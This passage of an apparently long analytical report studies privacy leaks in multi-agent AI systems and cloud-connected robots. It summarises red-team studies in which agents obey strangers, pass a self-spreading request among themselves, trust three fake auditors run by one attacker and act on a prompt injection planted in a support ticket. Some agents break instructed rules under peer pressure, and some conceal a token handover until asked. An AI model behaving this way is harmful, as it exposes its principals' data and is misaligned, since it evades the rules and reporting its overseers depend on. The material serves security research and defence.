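Ogundoyin and Ikram reused *AgentLeak*'s scenarios in an October 2026 preprint, which also examines the shape of the network and tests a message filter. They kept the 485 scenarios in which at least two agents with different roles exchange messages. *AgentLeak* counts a leak of any protected field, but they chose one forbidden item in each scenario, such as an account number, and tracked it through all seven channels. They ran each scenario twice, with a different value for that item each time, to check whether the value also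 influenced the agents' behaviour without appearing in any channel.

Most of the experiments used agents running on Qwen3-32B. Detection followed *AgentLeak*'s three passes, with Mistral-Small-24B, a model from a different developer, as the judge. To calibrate the judge, two experts labelled 300 passages that the first two passes could not settle. They identified 32 leaks and 267 clean passages, and one remained unresolved. The judge found 30 of the 32 leaks at a threshold of 0.50, but would have found only 26 at *AgentLeak*'s threshold of 0.72. It wrongly flagged 3 clean passages at either threshold. The lower threshold was better on this sample, but 32 leaks are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy precisely.

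The judge checks only whether the item appears in a channel. A separate set of permissions, which can depend on the recipient, determines whether that is a violation.

The experiment is limited to English scenarios from *AgentLeak*'s four fields. Its tools are scripted, so a tool call cannot show what a real insurer's database would return.

### Eight orchestration frameworks

Ogundoyin and Ikram used this method to compare eight orchestration frameworks. They ran the same scenarios in each, with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions. The leak rates in the table exclude disclosures that the permissions allow. The last column shows how often private values that the researchers could check, such as phone numbers or dates of birth, were correct.

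| Framework | Leak rate (%) | Correct values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.38 | 87.15 |
| LangChain | 25.50 | 25.59 |
| LangGraph | 23.71 | 26.40 |
| CrewAI | 21.01 | 27.75 |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.67 | 67.11 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.50 | 36.23 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.48 | 42.55 |
| Google ADK | 0.29 | 47.06 |

All eight systems ran on Qwen3-32B, so a safety test of that model alone would have given them all the same result.

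The leak rates seem to be percentages of channel events, such as single messages or tool calls, and not of scenarios. The paper's overall rate is 21.44%, but the plain average of the eight rates is 14.4%, so frameworks that produced more events must have had more weight in the overall rate. The 7,760 runs produced 214,853 events, or about 28 per run. At that average, Google ADK's rate would mean one leaking event about every 12 runs, and AutoGen's about 12 per run. A framework that generates many routine events will have a lower rate than one that generates few, even if the same items leak in both.

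Ogundoyin and Ikram treat the four frameworks with low rates as tied. They repeated the experiment at three higher temperatures, and the rates changed by up to 0.41 percentage points. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Neighbouring frameworks in the low group differ by less than that change, only 0.02 to 0.19 points. In the high group the smallest difference is 1.79 points, so the order there is more reliable. The paper's headline 150-fold spread is less stable because it is a ratio with Google ADK's tiny rate as the denominator. At the highest temperature, the ratio between the same two frameworks falls to about 108.

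A low leak rate does not always mean that agents withheld information. An agent that tries to pass on a date of birth but gets it wrong has not leaked the real one. Only 36% of the values that the researchers could check in LlamaIndex were correct, so errors may have prevented some leaks there. But these errors do not explain the gap between the two groups, because values in LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI were correct even less often, and those frameworks still leaked far more. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only exact copies.

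The results apply to the frameworks as the researchers set them up. Each framework coordinated its agents in its own way, such as through delegation, handoffs or a group chat. A group chat can show every message to every member, while a handoff can be limited to a short instruction. Developers can often change these settings, so AutoGen's 43% is not a fixed property of its design.

The test setup may also affect the measured leak rates. Ogundoyin and Ikram wrote their own adapter to convert the records of all eight frameworks into a common format. If the adapter captured less of what happened in one framework, that framework would appear to leak less. Tool inputs and tool results had the highest leak rates of any channel, and both depend on the scripted tools the researchers supplied.

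The comparison still corrects an earlier conclusion by El Yagoubi and colleagues, who found similar leak rates in CrewAI, AutoGPT, LangChain and MetaGPT and concluded that the problem was systemic across frameworks. CrewAI and LangChain are in the high group in the newer study too, but the earlier test included none of the four frameworks in the low group. Running each framework with several settings, and checking the adapter against the original records, would show how much of the gap comes from the frameworks themselves.

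## What do robots and other agents reveal to the cloud services they depend on?

A robot can withhold private information from the people in front of it while its software sends information about them to a remote server. The household robot, for example, could refuse to tell the guest about the owner's medication and then upload a recording of the refusal to its manufacturer without the guest noticing.

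In the teams of software agents described so far, a developer chose each agent's partners for a task. A robot also communicates with servers that its manufacturer chose, and its owner may not know they exist.

### Five links to the cloud

*From bits to atoms* divides an embodied AI system into four layers: physical parts, operating software, algorithms that perceive and decide, and cloud services and data. In a behavioural test, someone talks to the robot or moves near it and watches what it does. This mainly tests the physical and decision-making layers. The table lists five links to the cloud that such a test can easily miss.

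| Link | Purpose | What it can send out |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Monitoring the robot's condition | Battery levels, joint positions, lists of running programs |
| Remote updates | Installing new software | The robot's identity and software version |
| Cloud-hosted models | Interpreting speech and images | Recordings, pictures and text |
| Fleet learning | Improving many robots from the experience of each | Recordings, or changes to a shared model |
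| Remote operators | Helping a robot that is stuck | Live video and sound |

How quickly a function must respond largely determines whether it can run in the cloud. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, gives the example of GR00T N1, a model that controls robots. Its module for understanding images and language runs 10 times a second, and its module for producing movements runs 120 times a second. Balance control has to stay on board because a humanoid may fall if a correction arrives late, but planning and learning can tolerate the delay of a connection to a server. This division raises a privacy concern because the functions that are easiest to move off the robot include those that process what people say and do.

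The same movement can also send data to different recipients. Nguyen and colleagues describe OmniH2O, a control system that accepts commands from a virtual-reality headset, a camera or OpenAI's GPT-4o. A bystander might see the robot pick up a cup the same way each time without knowing whether a person or a company's model had chosen the action.

Remote operators add a further difficulty because they tend to look in when something unusual is happening. Fleet-DAgger, another system in the survey, directs human attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks, and uses the operators' corrections to improve a shared model. In a home, the robot might ask for help because someone is lying on the floor. The operator who then sees the room is a new recipient of information about the home, as is the database that stores the correction.

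A software update can make a test result out of date. Overnight, a manufacturer can make a robot start sending additional data to the cloud without changing anything the robot does in the room.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

The main public evidence about a humanoid robot's cloud traffic comes from two September 2025 papers on the G1, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, examined its software and monitored its connections. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), summarises this work and adds findings by Makris and Finisterre.

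Three of the robot's programs connected to outside servers:

- One reported the robot's condition.
- One managed software updates and could receive commands.
- One supported spoken conversation through a separate server.

The reporting and update programs connected within five seconds of the robot's startup and reconnected automatically after an interruption. The conversation program did not check its server's identity, so someone on the network path between them could impersonate the server and read the exchange.

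The reports travelled in encrypted form, so the researchers recorded them inside the robot just before encryption. Their recording, made on 9 September 2025, lasted ten minutes. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds, which would come to 288 reports and about 1.3 megabytes a day. Each report contained:

- the battery's charge, voltages and temperatures
- the robot's orientation and the state of its joints
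- a list of its programs, including those for voice and vision, and whether each was running
- its use of processor, memory and storage

Much of this data would help a manufacturer find faults, but it can also reveal something about the people nearby, even though none of it is a recording of them. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from a research institute at the Czech Technical University, argues that motion data collected over a long period can reveal habits, routines and even the layout of a building. The G1's reports are more likely to reveal routines than layout. A reading every five minutes could show when a household uses its robot, and so perhaps when people are at home and awake, but it is too infrequent to trace the robot's path from room to room.

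### Did the robot send audio or video?

The abstract of the longer paper lists audio and visual data among the information the G1 transmitted. In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they could not confirm this from their limited inspection.

They did find equipment and software that could do it. The robot's microphones, camera and laser scanner published continuous streams on its internal network, where other programs could read them. The robot also contained software for streaming video through Amazon's cloud. Mayoral-Vilches counted more than 40 internal data streams and described them as available for "potential transmission". These streams could be a source of leaks, but their existence does not show that any data left the building.

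These streams create a risk even without the cloud because they were unencrypted, and the researchers report that a device on the same local network could listen to them. A guest's infected laptop might therefore give an attacker more direct access to the robot's microphone than the manufacturer's server would.

The amount of traffic gives another clue, but the longer paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports a steady rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server. It also reports that the robot sent this server 187,378 bytes in ten minutes, which is an average of

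187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second.

This is about 400 times lower. Mayoral-Vilches calls the higher figure a "delivery rate", which in network tools means the speed of a connection while data is moving, so it may describe short bursts. If the byte count is right, the traffic was less than an ordinary mobile phone call needs, so the robot did not send live video to this server. The traffic could still easily have included text, such as a transcript of a conversation.

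At most three of the periodic reports could be sent in ten minutes, which accounts for about 14 kilobytes, or 7% of the total byte count. Some of the rest may be overhead from keeping a connection open, but the size and timing of the reports don't show what it was. The count also excludes traffic to the conversation server, where a transcript would be most likely to go.

### Notice, consent and the law

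Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way for an owner to opt out. The robot also had no light or sound to show that it was recording or transmitting. Unitree encrypts the configuration files, and a supervising program restarts any service that stops, so an owner cannot easily turn off the reports.

From this he concludes that the G1 breaches Articles 6 and 13 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, and Article 13 requires an organisation that collects such data from people to tell them what it is doing and why.

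The Article 13 claim is stronger, provided that Unitree gave no notice elsewhere, such as in its app or sales documents. Lack of consent alone does not establish the Article 6 claim, because consent is only one of six lawful bases. Unitree might argue that battery monitoring falls under another, such as a contract with the customer or its legitimate interests. Both articles apply only to personal data, so both claims also depend on whether Unitree can connect a robot's reports to an identifiable person. The shorter paper's conclusion refers to "potential violations", which fits the evidence better than the definite wording of its abstract.

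Contextual integrity raises a problem that an opt-in screen would not solve. The owner may agree to uploads when setting up the robot, but a guest whose voice the robot later picks up has not agreed to them.

### Unitree's reply and the lack of independent checks

Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, and both papers recommend defences based on the kind of AI security software it develops. This is a good reason to want an independent check, but a weaker reason to doubt the recorded messages, which another laboratory could try to reproduce. However, in the longer paper he also gave the G1's security an overall grade of B+ and judged it better than the industry average.

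Unitree responded on 29 September 2025, after researchers had also disclosed a separate flaw in its robots' Bluetooth setup. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the company said it had completed most of the fixes for "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and would release them soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent* (2025) reports that Unitree described its robots as designed for offline use by default. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reports that the company also disputes the account of the G1's data collection and says it does not collect private or sensitive data without authorisation.

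These replies may be consistent with the recording. A robot that has never joined a Wi-Fi network cannot send reports over one, though it might start as soon as its owner connects it. Unitree might also not consider battery and joint readings private or sensitive. The disagreement would then be partly about what counts as private, and the company could settle some of it by publishing a full list of what each program sends.

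Alias Robotics later examined Unitree's updates, and its *Insecure Humanoids* reports that the periodic telemetry to servers in China continued. This second observation comes from the same interested party.

According to CIIRC, the public evidence comes mainly from the two 2025 papers, and nobody has replicated it at scale across the robot's software versions. Humanoid Guide reports that no independent audit of the whole platform has resolved the dispute. The same article describes the allegation as regular transmission of audio, video and location, which is more than the shorter paper reports as confirmed.

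A useful replication would record the traffic of a G1 running current software, once in an empty, silent room and once while people talked and moved around. If the traffic to the telemetry servers stayed the same, it would be unlikely to include live sound or video. Researchers would still need to read the messages to rule out recordings that the robot stored and sent later.

### One cloud service, many robots

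A robot's cloud link can expose many homes at once. In 2025, two security researchers reported that Unitree had installed an apparent backdoor on its earlier Go1 robot dogs. The backdoor allowed anyone to spy on customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). An official vulnerability listing rated the problem critical.

Unitree has a different explanation. The Go1 used another company's tunnel service, which keeps a connection open so that someone can reach a device from outside its local network. According to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, hackers illegally obtained the service's management keys and used them to control customers' robots and view their video. The article adds that the problem affected only the Go1 series, which Unitree released in 2021 and has since discontinued,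 and that later robots never used the service.

Axios describes the weakness as something Unitree built in, while Unitree blames a theft. In both accounts, the weakness lay in a service that many robots shared, so a tester could have examined one Go1 for weeks and found that it behaved well without learning who else held a key to it.

### Three risks of connecting robots

Nguyen and colleagues separate the dangers that a single robot can handle by itself from three that a network adds: staleness, correlation and propagation. They focus mainly on physical safety, but each of these three risks has a counterpart in the handling of private information.

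Information is stale when it arrives too late to describe the current situation. If two humanoids are carrying a shelf and one stumbles, the other may briefly follow a plan that no longer applies. The evidence for physical harm is limited. Nguyen and colleagues found only two studies that reported falls under communication delays, both with simulated robots. Permissions can become stale too. An owner might allow one robot to discuss a medical appointment with a visitor and then withdraw the permission, while a second robot still follows the old rule.

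Failures are correlated when many robots fail together because they depend on the same process. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of synchronised transmissions, which can make shared information out of date for several robots at once. In Unitree's account of the Go1, the shared dependency was a set of keys rather than a radio channel. Like a misunderstanding shared between agents, a shared fault can leave the average number of leaks unchanged but concentrate them, so that many years pass without any and then every owner's information leaks at once.

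Propagation is the spread of an error or attack from one robot to others. A corrupted contribution to a shared model can affect every robot that downloads the next version. The survey describes a fleet-learning system that sends a complete new model to every robot after each update. None of the studies of shared experience it reviewed examined how unsafe updates could spread. Propagation does not always need the cloud. The researchers who found the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots told IEEE Spectrum that an infected robot could infect others within range. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so the spread remains a prediction.

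Mistaken beliefs about people can spread the same way. Suppose one robot wrongly concludes that a visitor is the owner's nurse and shares this with the household's other robots. Each of them may then disclose medical details to the visitor while following its own rules correctly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that shared estimates about people include their source, scope, uncertainty and period of validity. A robot that received "nurse, according to one remark this morning" would have a reason to ask before disclosing anything.

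### The safety floor

Nguyen and colleagues propose that every robot keep a "safety floor", the protection that remains when it has no network support. This includes keeping its balance, limiting the force it applies to people, blocking dangerous movements and falling in a way that reduces damage. Any function that needs the network should fall back on this protection when communication fails. In one system they describe, the robot keeps its fast feedback on board and reuses the server's last result if a new one arrives late.

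The floor protects people's bodies but does little for their privacy. Losing the connection stops uploads temporarily, but the robot may store its recordings and send them when the connection returns. A privacy floor would need its own rule, such as deleting recordings the robot no longer needs or holding them until someone approves the upload. Timing matters more for privacy than for movement, because a robot can sometimes recover from a stumble but cannot retrieve a recording that another company has copied.

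Beyond the minimum safeguards, the survey recommends checking that information is fresh, verifying shared knowledge before it reaches the whole fleet, and recording where instructions and human approvals came from. These recommendations are sensible, but the survey does not test them together. None of the test platforms it compares combines humanoid bodies, several agents, realistic network conditions, physical interaction and people.

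### What contacts reveal

Encryption can prevent outsiders from reading an upload, but they can still see that it took place. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, studied how much this reveals about software agents. The study assumes that encryption works perfectly, and gives the observer only five facts about each message *m*:

obs(*m*) = (source, destination, time, length, direction).

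The sources and destinations form a communication graph, in which a link means that two parties were in contact. This graph shows which routes the agents used, when, and how heavily, whereas an interaction graph shows where information could flow.

Agents' names make the contacts between them easier to interpret. Agents often advertise what they do, so a search for a contract-review agent reveals something about the task to the directory before the task begins. In Dangol's example, an assistant contacts agents for sanctions screening, payments and contract review, which suggests that someone is preparing an international deal. If the household assistant contacted a pharmacy's agent every month, an observer could guess that someone in the home takes regular medication.

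To test how well a program could make such guesses, Dangol, an independent researcher, collected 270 workflows across nine types of task from official sample agents that used real OpenAI and Gemini models. A classifier that saw only the five facts identified the type of task correctly 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Its accuracy was 37% after the first 30% of a workflow and reached 67% by the 40% mark, so an observer could often identify a task while the agents were still working on it.

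The classifier recognised tasks it had seen before. Each type of task came in three versions, each using a different combination of agents. When Dangol trained the classifier without one version and tested it on that version, accuracy fell to 18%, and the classifier never identified seven of the nine types. The result applies to someone who watches a company or household repeat the same routines, and gives little reason to think that the contacts would reveal a new kind of task.

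In this collection, most of the information came from timing and volume, because the agents all worked behind one coordinator and their addresses revealed little. Giving the agents fresh addresses for every workflow barely changed the result. A separate test examined each kind of clue alone, using simulated workflows with timings and sizes measured on real connections. It included six types of task, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

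| Clue available to the classifier | Tasks identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Addresses | 100 |
| Time between messages | 84 |
| Size of messages | 68 |
| Order and number of messages | 45 |

Simulated tasks are cleaner than real ones, so these percentages are probably too high for ordinary traffic. But they show that hiding a single clue achieves little, because the others still identify many of the tasks.

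The same reasoning applies to a robot, and some of its links would reveal more than others. If the robot sends a report of nearly constant size every 300 seconds, an outside observer learns little except that the robot is on. A conversation program that sends data only when someone speaks would reveal when people talk to the robot and roughly for how long, even if the observer couldn't read the data.

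Agent traffic is not unusually easy to interpret. Dangol applied the same method to the internal traffic of an ordinary large computing system and identified 92% of its tasks, compared with 66% for agents on the same set of clues. But the company that can watch an internal system's traffic runs the system and already knows what it is doing, whereas agents contact one another across organisations, so outsiders can observe their messages.

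An observer can also act on what it learns. In a closed test by Dangol, one agent repeatedly prepared to claim a scarce slot, and an observer that saw only the start of the encrypted exchange tried to claim it first. Over 100 rounds, the observer took the slot in every high-value case, while a rival that guessed blindly would have succeeded in half of them. Dangol built both the agents and the slot for the experiment, so it shows that such a race is possible, but not how often anyone could win one in practice.

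### Who is in a position to watch

To find likely observers, Dangol examined the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. The registry listed 1,424 distinct endpoints that an agent could reach over the internet, and Dangol identified the company whose network stood in front of each one.

| Companies | Share of endpoints (%) |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 42 |
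| Cloudflare, Amazon and Google | 75 |
| The ten largest | 92 |

These shares measure hosting, and a host sees only part of the communication graph. Cloudflare can observe messages to the endpoints it fronts, but not what the same assistant sends to an endpoint behind Amazon. It also may not know which user sent a message, since the visible address can be the developer's rather than the user's if the assistant runs on its developer's servers.

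A simple calculation shows how much one host might see. Suppose that a task uses three endpoints, picked at random from the registry. The probability that Cloudflare fronts at least one of them is

1 − 0.58³ ≈ 0.80,

but the probability that it fronts all three is only

0.42³ ≈ 0.07.

Cloudflare would see part of most tasks, but very few complete tasks. If the three largest companies combined their records, they would see all three contacts in about two in five tasks.

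Agents don't pick endpoints at random, and a few popular services may receive most of the traffic. Dangol argues that a company that fronts 42% of endpoints observes a large fraction of all contacts, but this is true only if those endpoints receive a large fraction of the traffic. The registry does not show how often agents use each endpoint, and it includes experimental projects that may have hardly any users. Such a registry would not normally list a manufacturer's private telemetry server, like those that the G1 contacted.

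For a similar reason, the 67% accuracy does not carry over to a host. Dangol's classifier could use the messages from every stage of a workflow, whereas a host would have to recognise the task from only the stages it served. However, a host may see more than the five facts. Companies that relay a website's traffic often decrypt it before passing it on, and one that does could read the agents' messages unless the agents add another layer of encryption.

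## How do agents draw secrets out of one another?

An agent can ask another agent on the same network about its business, while a company that relays their traffic has to guess it from the pattern of contacts. Agents tend to answer their peers, and they often cannot check who a peer works for or why it is asking. A peer may also be passing on someone else's request without any sign of this.

### Asking for the same thing another way

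*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents in a live laboratory. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a lasting memory and its own virtual computer. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

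Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. According to an unofficial online summary, also called *Agents of Chaos*, agents gave 124 private emails to non-owners. It also says that one agent refused to give out a social security number but forwarded the email containing it when asked. Northeastern Global News, a university news service, reports that an agent refused to arrange a meeting between Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, and a colleague, but gave Riedl the colleague's email address so that he could arrange it himself.

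This weakness matters in a team because agents often ask each other for whole documents. In the household, H might refuse to tell C which drugs O takes, but forward the pharmacy's email, which lists them, when C asks for a delivery date. A test that only asked H to name the drugs would record the refusal and miss this leak.

An agent can also fail while trying to keep a secret. One of the six agents disabled its own email program to protect confidential information but never properly checked that the information was gone.

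In the study by Shapira and colleagues, most of the requests came from people rather than other agents. The study describes eleven cases of failure and five in which the agents resisted, but it does not report how often either happens. In one of the five, agents coordinated over suspicious requests, and according to the unofficial summary, one agent warned another about a recurring pattern of manipulation without being prompted.

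### A request that spreads by itself

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) focuses on what agents do to each other. Its researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a human. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes, so they could act without waiting for instructions. They posted on a forum, sent private messages and traded goods, and they had weeks of conversation history.

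In one test, an attacker asked a single agent to play a game in which it would send back private data from its principal's wallet and pass the request to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did both. The request then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made more than 100 calls to language models at their principals' expense.

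In computer security, a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm exploits a flaw in software, but this one needed only agents that follow instructions from peers.

Each agent passed the request to just one other, so a single refusal would have ended the chain. If each agent complies with probability *q*, independently of the others, the request gets through all six with probability *q*^6. This is less than 2% when *q* is 0.5 and about 53% when *q* is 0.9. Either these agents complied almost every time, or the researchers reported a success from several attempts. The post does not give the number of attempts.

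A request that told each agent to contact three others would be harder to stop. On average, it would reach more agents at each step as long as more than a third of recipients complied, at least until it ran out of new agents. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times agents can pass a message on.

### Three accounts with one controller

A cautious agent might ask someone else to confirm a strange request. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, the attacker exploited this by registering three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account wrote to the same agent about a fake audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to check the story ended up asking the attacker.

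Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds, then named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its standing instructions, which could affect everything it did later.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose an unknown account lies about an audit one time in ten. Three independent accounts would all lie only one time in a thousand, but three accounts with the same controller would all lie one time in ten. The victim could not reliably tell these cases apart, although three messages in eight seconds could have been a warning sign.

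Agents the attacker doesn't control can also give false confirmation. When the attacker manipulated one agent into accusing another on the forum, 42 agents wrote 299 comments, and some of these agents invented details that supported the accusation.

### A go-between that hid who was asking

In the test closest to the household example, a principal had trusted an agent called Bob with a medical schedule, a disability accommodation, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. Without ever writing to Bob, the attacker told another agent, Charlie, that Charlie's job was to help Bob settle in, and asked Charlie for a report on Bob's setup.

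Charlie wrote its own friendly introduction instead of forwarding this message, and expanded the request into a list of questions. Over five messages, Bob revealed all four kinds of information, and Charlie reported them to the attacker. Charlie's principal did not know the agent was doing this.

Charlie's rewriting removed every trace of the attacker from the messages that Bob received. A filter that recognised the attacker's wording could have caught the first message, but none of the ones sent to Bob. Bob's record would show only a helpful colleague asking reasonable questions. An investigator would have to connect it to Charlie's record to find the attacker, which is why Microsoft Research recommends keeping provenance logs, which record where information and requests came from.

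In the household, C could likewise ask H D's question about O's absences at eight o'clock, using C's own words. To H, the question would seem to come from a peer that already helps run the home rather than from a delivery company.

### Agents that resisted

Some agents on Microsoft's platform refused to cooperate. One rejected the fictitious audit, saying that "a chorus is not a credential". Another, whose instructions contained only a general reminder to protect its principal's private data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. A third wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

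Protective habits may therefore spread through a network much as disclosures seemed to spread through the simulated forum in *Got a Secret?*. But the evidence is thin. Microsoft Research does not report how many agents refused before and after the manifesto appeared, or which models they ran on. Agents that echoed the manifesto might have refused anyway, for instance because their own memories included an earlier attack. Running two copies of the platform, one with the manifesto and one without, would help show whether the manifesto led agents to refuse.

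Microsoft Research also claims that testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce any of these patterns. This is true of the complete sequences, since a lone agent cannot pass a request around a circle, but it is too strong a claim about their parts. A tester could use a script to ask Bob the same friendly questions, and separately check whether Charlie accepts errands from strangers. Those tests might reveal both weaknesses, but somebody would still have to realise that an attacker could combine them.

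The post gives no success rates for any of its attacks, so it establishes that they can work but not how often they do.

### Trading a secret for help

Two later experiments did measure rates. Both were inspired by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident.

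The American company AE Studio ran the first of these experiments at an internal hackathon in autumn 2026. Researchers asked nine AI models to repair a faulty pricing service. Each agent held a secret token, a string of characters that works like a password, and had explicit instructions not to share it. A forum with a "swarm" of 24 other agents offered the solution, but newcomers first had to post their token and run an unknown installation script. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* gives the results of 181 runs with the swarm and compares them with results from an ordinary forum.

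| What the agent did | Swarm forum (%) | Ordinary forum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the token | 15 | 2 |
| Ran the script | 24 | 0 |

Press accounts do not report whether the ordinary forum also included a demand for the token. If it did not, the difference may show only that agents give away more secrets when asked. To measure the effect of the swarm itself, the researchers would need a forum where a single agent made the same demand and offered the same solution.

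Agents were less careful when threatened with replacement. Agents that learned this was their last attempt, and that another agent would replace them if they failed, ran the script 34% of the time, compared with 19% for agents that received no such threat.

Agents also approached the swarm without an invitation. In a separate test of 49 runs, only leftover notes pointed agents to the forum, according to a social media post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026). Agents opened the forum in 80% of runs and signed up in 59%. Three agents (about 6%) posted the token, and five ran the script.

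Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, expects the same problem with anything an agent should keep private, but the experiment did not test this. A token is clearly labeled as a secret, which may make it easier to protect than a medication schedule that an agent has to mention in some messages and leave out of others. But the agents in the experiment also had a strong incentive to give up the token, because they got the answer to their task in return.

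### Twenty-seven handovers or 43?

TechRadar also reports that 43 agents handed over the token and 117 ran the script. These totals do not match the percentages, because 15% of 181 runs is about 27 handovers and 24% is about 43 script executions.

The totals most likely include other runs. The test with leftover notes accounts for three more handovers and five more script runs. The hackathon must also have included many more runs if, as TechRadar reports, GPT-6.1 Sol alone had 50 trials, because 181 runs split equally among nine models would be only about 20 each. A reporter might instead have confused two figures, since 24% implies 43 script runs, but that would not explain the 117. The 15% and 24% are more useful than the totals because they come with a known number of runs.

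Most agents told their users about the handover only when asked. Of the 43 agents, 8 volunteered the information and all 43 admitted it when asked. For the script, the figures were 15 and 109 out of 117. A user who routinely asked an agent whether it had shared any secrets would therefore have learned much more than one who waited to be told.

### Watching teammates change course

The second experiment isolated the influence of peers by scripting all of them. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes how the security company Check Point tested one agent running on an unnamed "leading frontier model". The agent belonged to a finance team and had to write a report. The report required a file from a folder the agent had been instructed not to open, so it could obey only by reporting that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates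 that the researchers had written for its ten teammates.

They repeated each condition hundreds of times and counted how often the agent opened the folder. The agent's behaviour varied between series of runs, so each series had its own baseline.

| What the teammates did | Baseline (%) | Folder opened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban no longer applied | 33 | 11 |
| Argued that obeying would cost more than a brief look | 33 | 9 |
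| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33 | 17 |
| One agreed with the rule, then broke it | 33 | 48 |
| Four agreed with the rule, then broke it | 44 | 74 |
| Eight agreed with the rule, then broke it | 44 | 98 |

Arguments made the agent more obedient, but the example of teammates changing course made it less obedient, even though they didn't ask it to follow them or give it reasons. Laurmaa compares the result with Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was plainly wrong.

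The agent may have concluded that the restriction had been lifted, rather than conformed to the group. It had seen an unverified message saying so, which became more plausible when eight teammates who had accepted the rule suddenly ignored it. Laurmaa similarly suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information. A condition in which eight teammates quietly opened the folder from the start would help separate the effect of their numbers from the effect of their change of mind.

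The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed course. It never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation. AE Studio's agents usually admitted what they had done, but such an admission would not show why an agent did it. To find out, an investigator would need the messages the agent had read beforehand.

The researchers adjusted the scenario until the agent was roughly undecided, which makes any influence easier to detect, so the 98% does not estimate how often agents break rules at work. The agent also read a forbidden file rather than sending one, so the experiment concerns obedience more than leakage. Check Point sells software that blocks unauthorised actions by agents, which Laurmaa recommends at the end of the article.

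Direct requests worked fairly often on AE Studio's agents but backfired on Check Point's. One possible reason is that the swarm offered something the agents needed, whereas Check Point's teammates offered only arguments or reminders of past help. The choice of models may matter as much, since Check Point tested only one.

### Agents that can call one another by default

In these experiments, agents leaked secrets when they gave in to outsiders or colleagues. A leak can also begin when an agent uses a colleague's abilities to do something it could not do alone.

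ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests and other internal work. One of its AI agents might read a support ticket, another look up customer records and a third update the system. By default, these agents can call on each other for help. In late 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that this default could let an attacker steal data through a support ticket, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*.

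Costello wrote a ticket instructing any AI agent that read it to email him sensitive information from somebody else's ticket. This technique, called prompt injection, puts commands in text that an agent should treat only as data. The agent that read the ticket had a simple task, such as sorting tickets into categories. It recruited one agent that could read records and another that could send email, and together they carried out the request.

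The agents worked with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator, and none of them broke into anything. A tester who examined the ticket-sorting agent alone might have judged it harmless because it could not send email, but it could also use the abilities of every agent it could call.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. According to AdExchanger, this position makes some sense because customers are buying a group of specialists that can cooperate. Costello says only human approval would fix the problem, and he accepts that this would undermine the automation. He would still prefer the connections to stay off until a customer turns them on. That would remove the route in companies that do not need the connections, but it would not make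 the agents any better at recognising a malicious ticket.

### Weak models or risky connections?

These leaks could come from weak models that would disclose secrets to anyone who asked, in which case a developer would buy a better model. But they could instead come from networks that put capable models in situations they handle badly, and the developer would then need to change how the agents are connected.

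The strongest evidence for the first explanation is how much the models differed in AE Studio's trials. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request from the swarm in its 50 trials. De Lucena says that most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are cheaper, open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The swarm and the task were the same, so the models must account for much of the difference.

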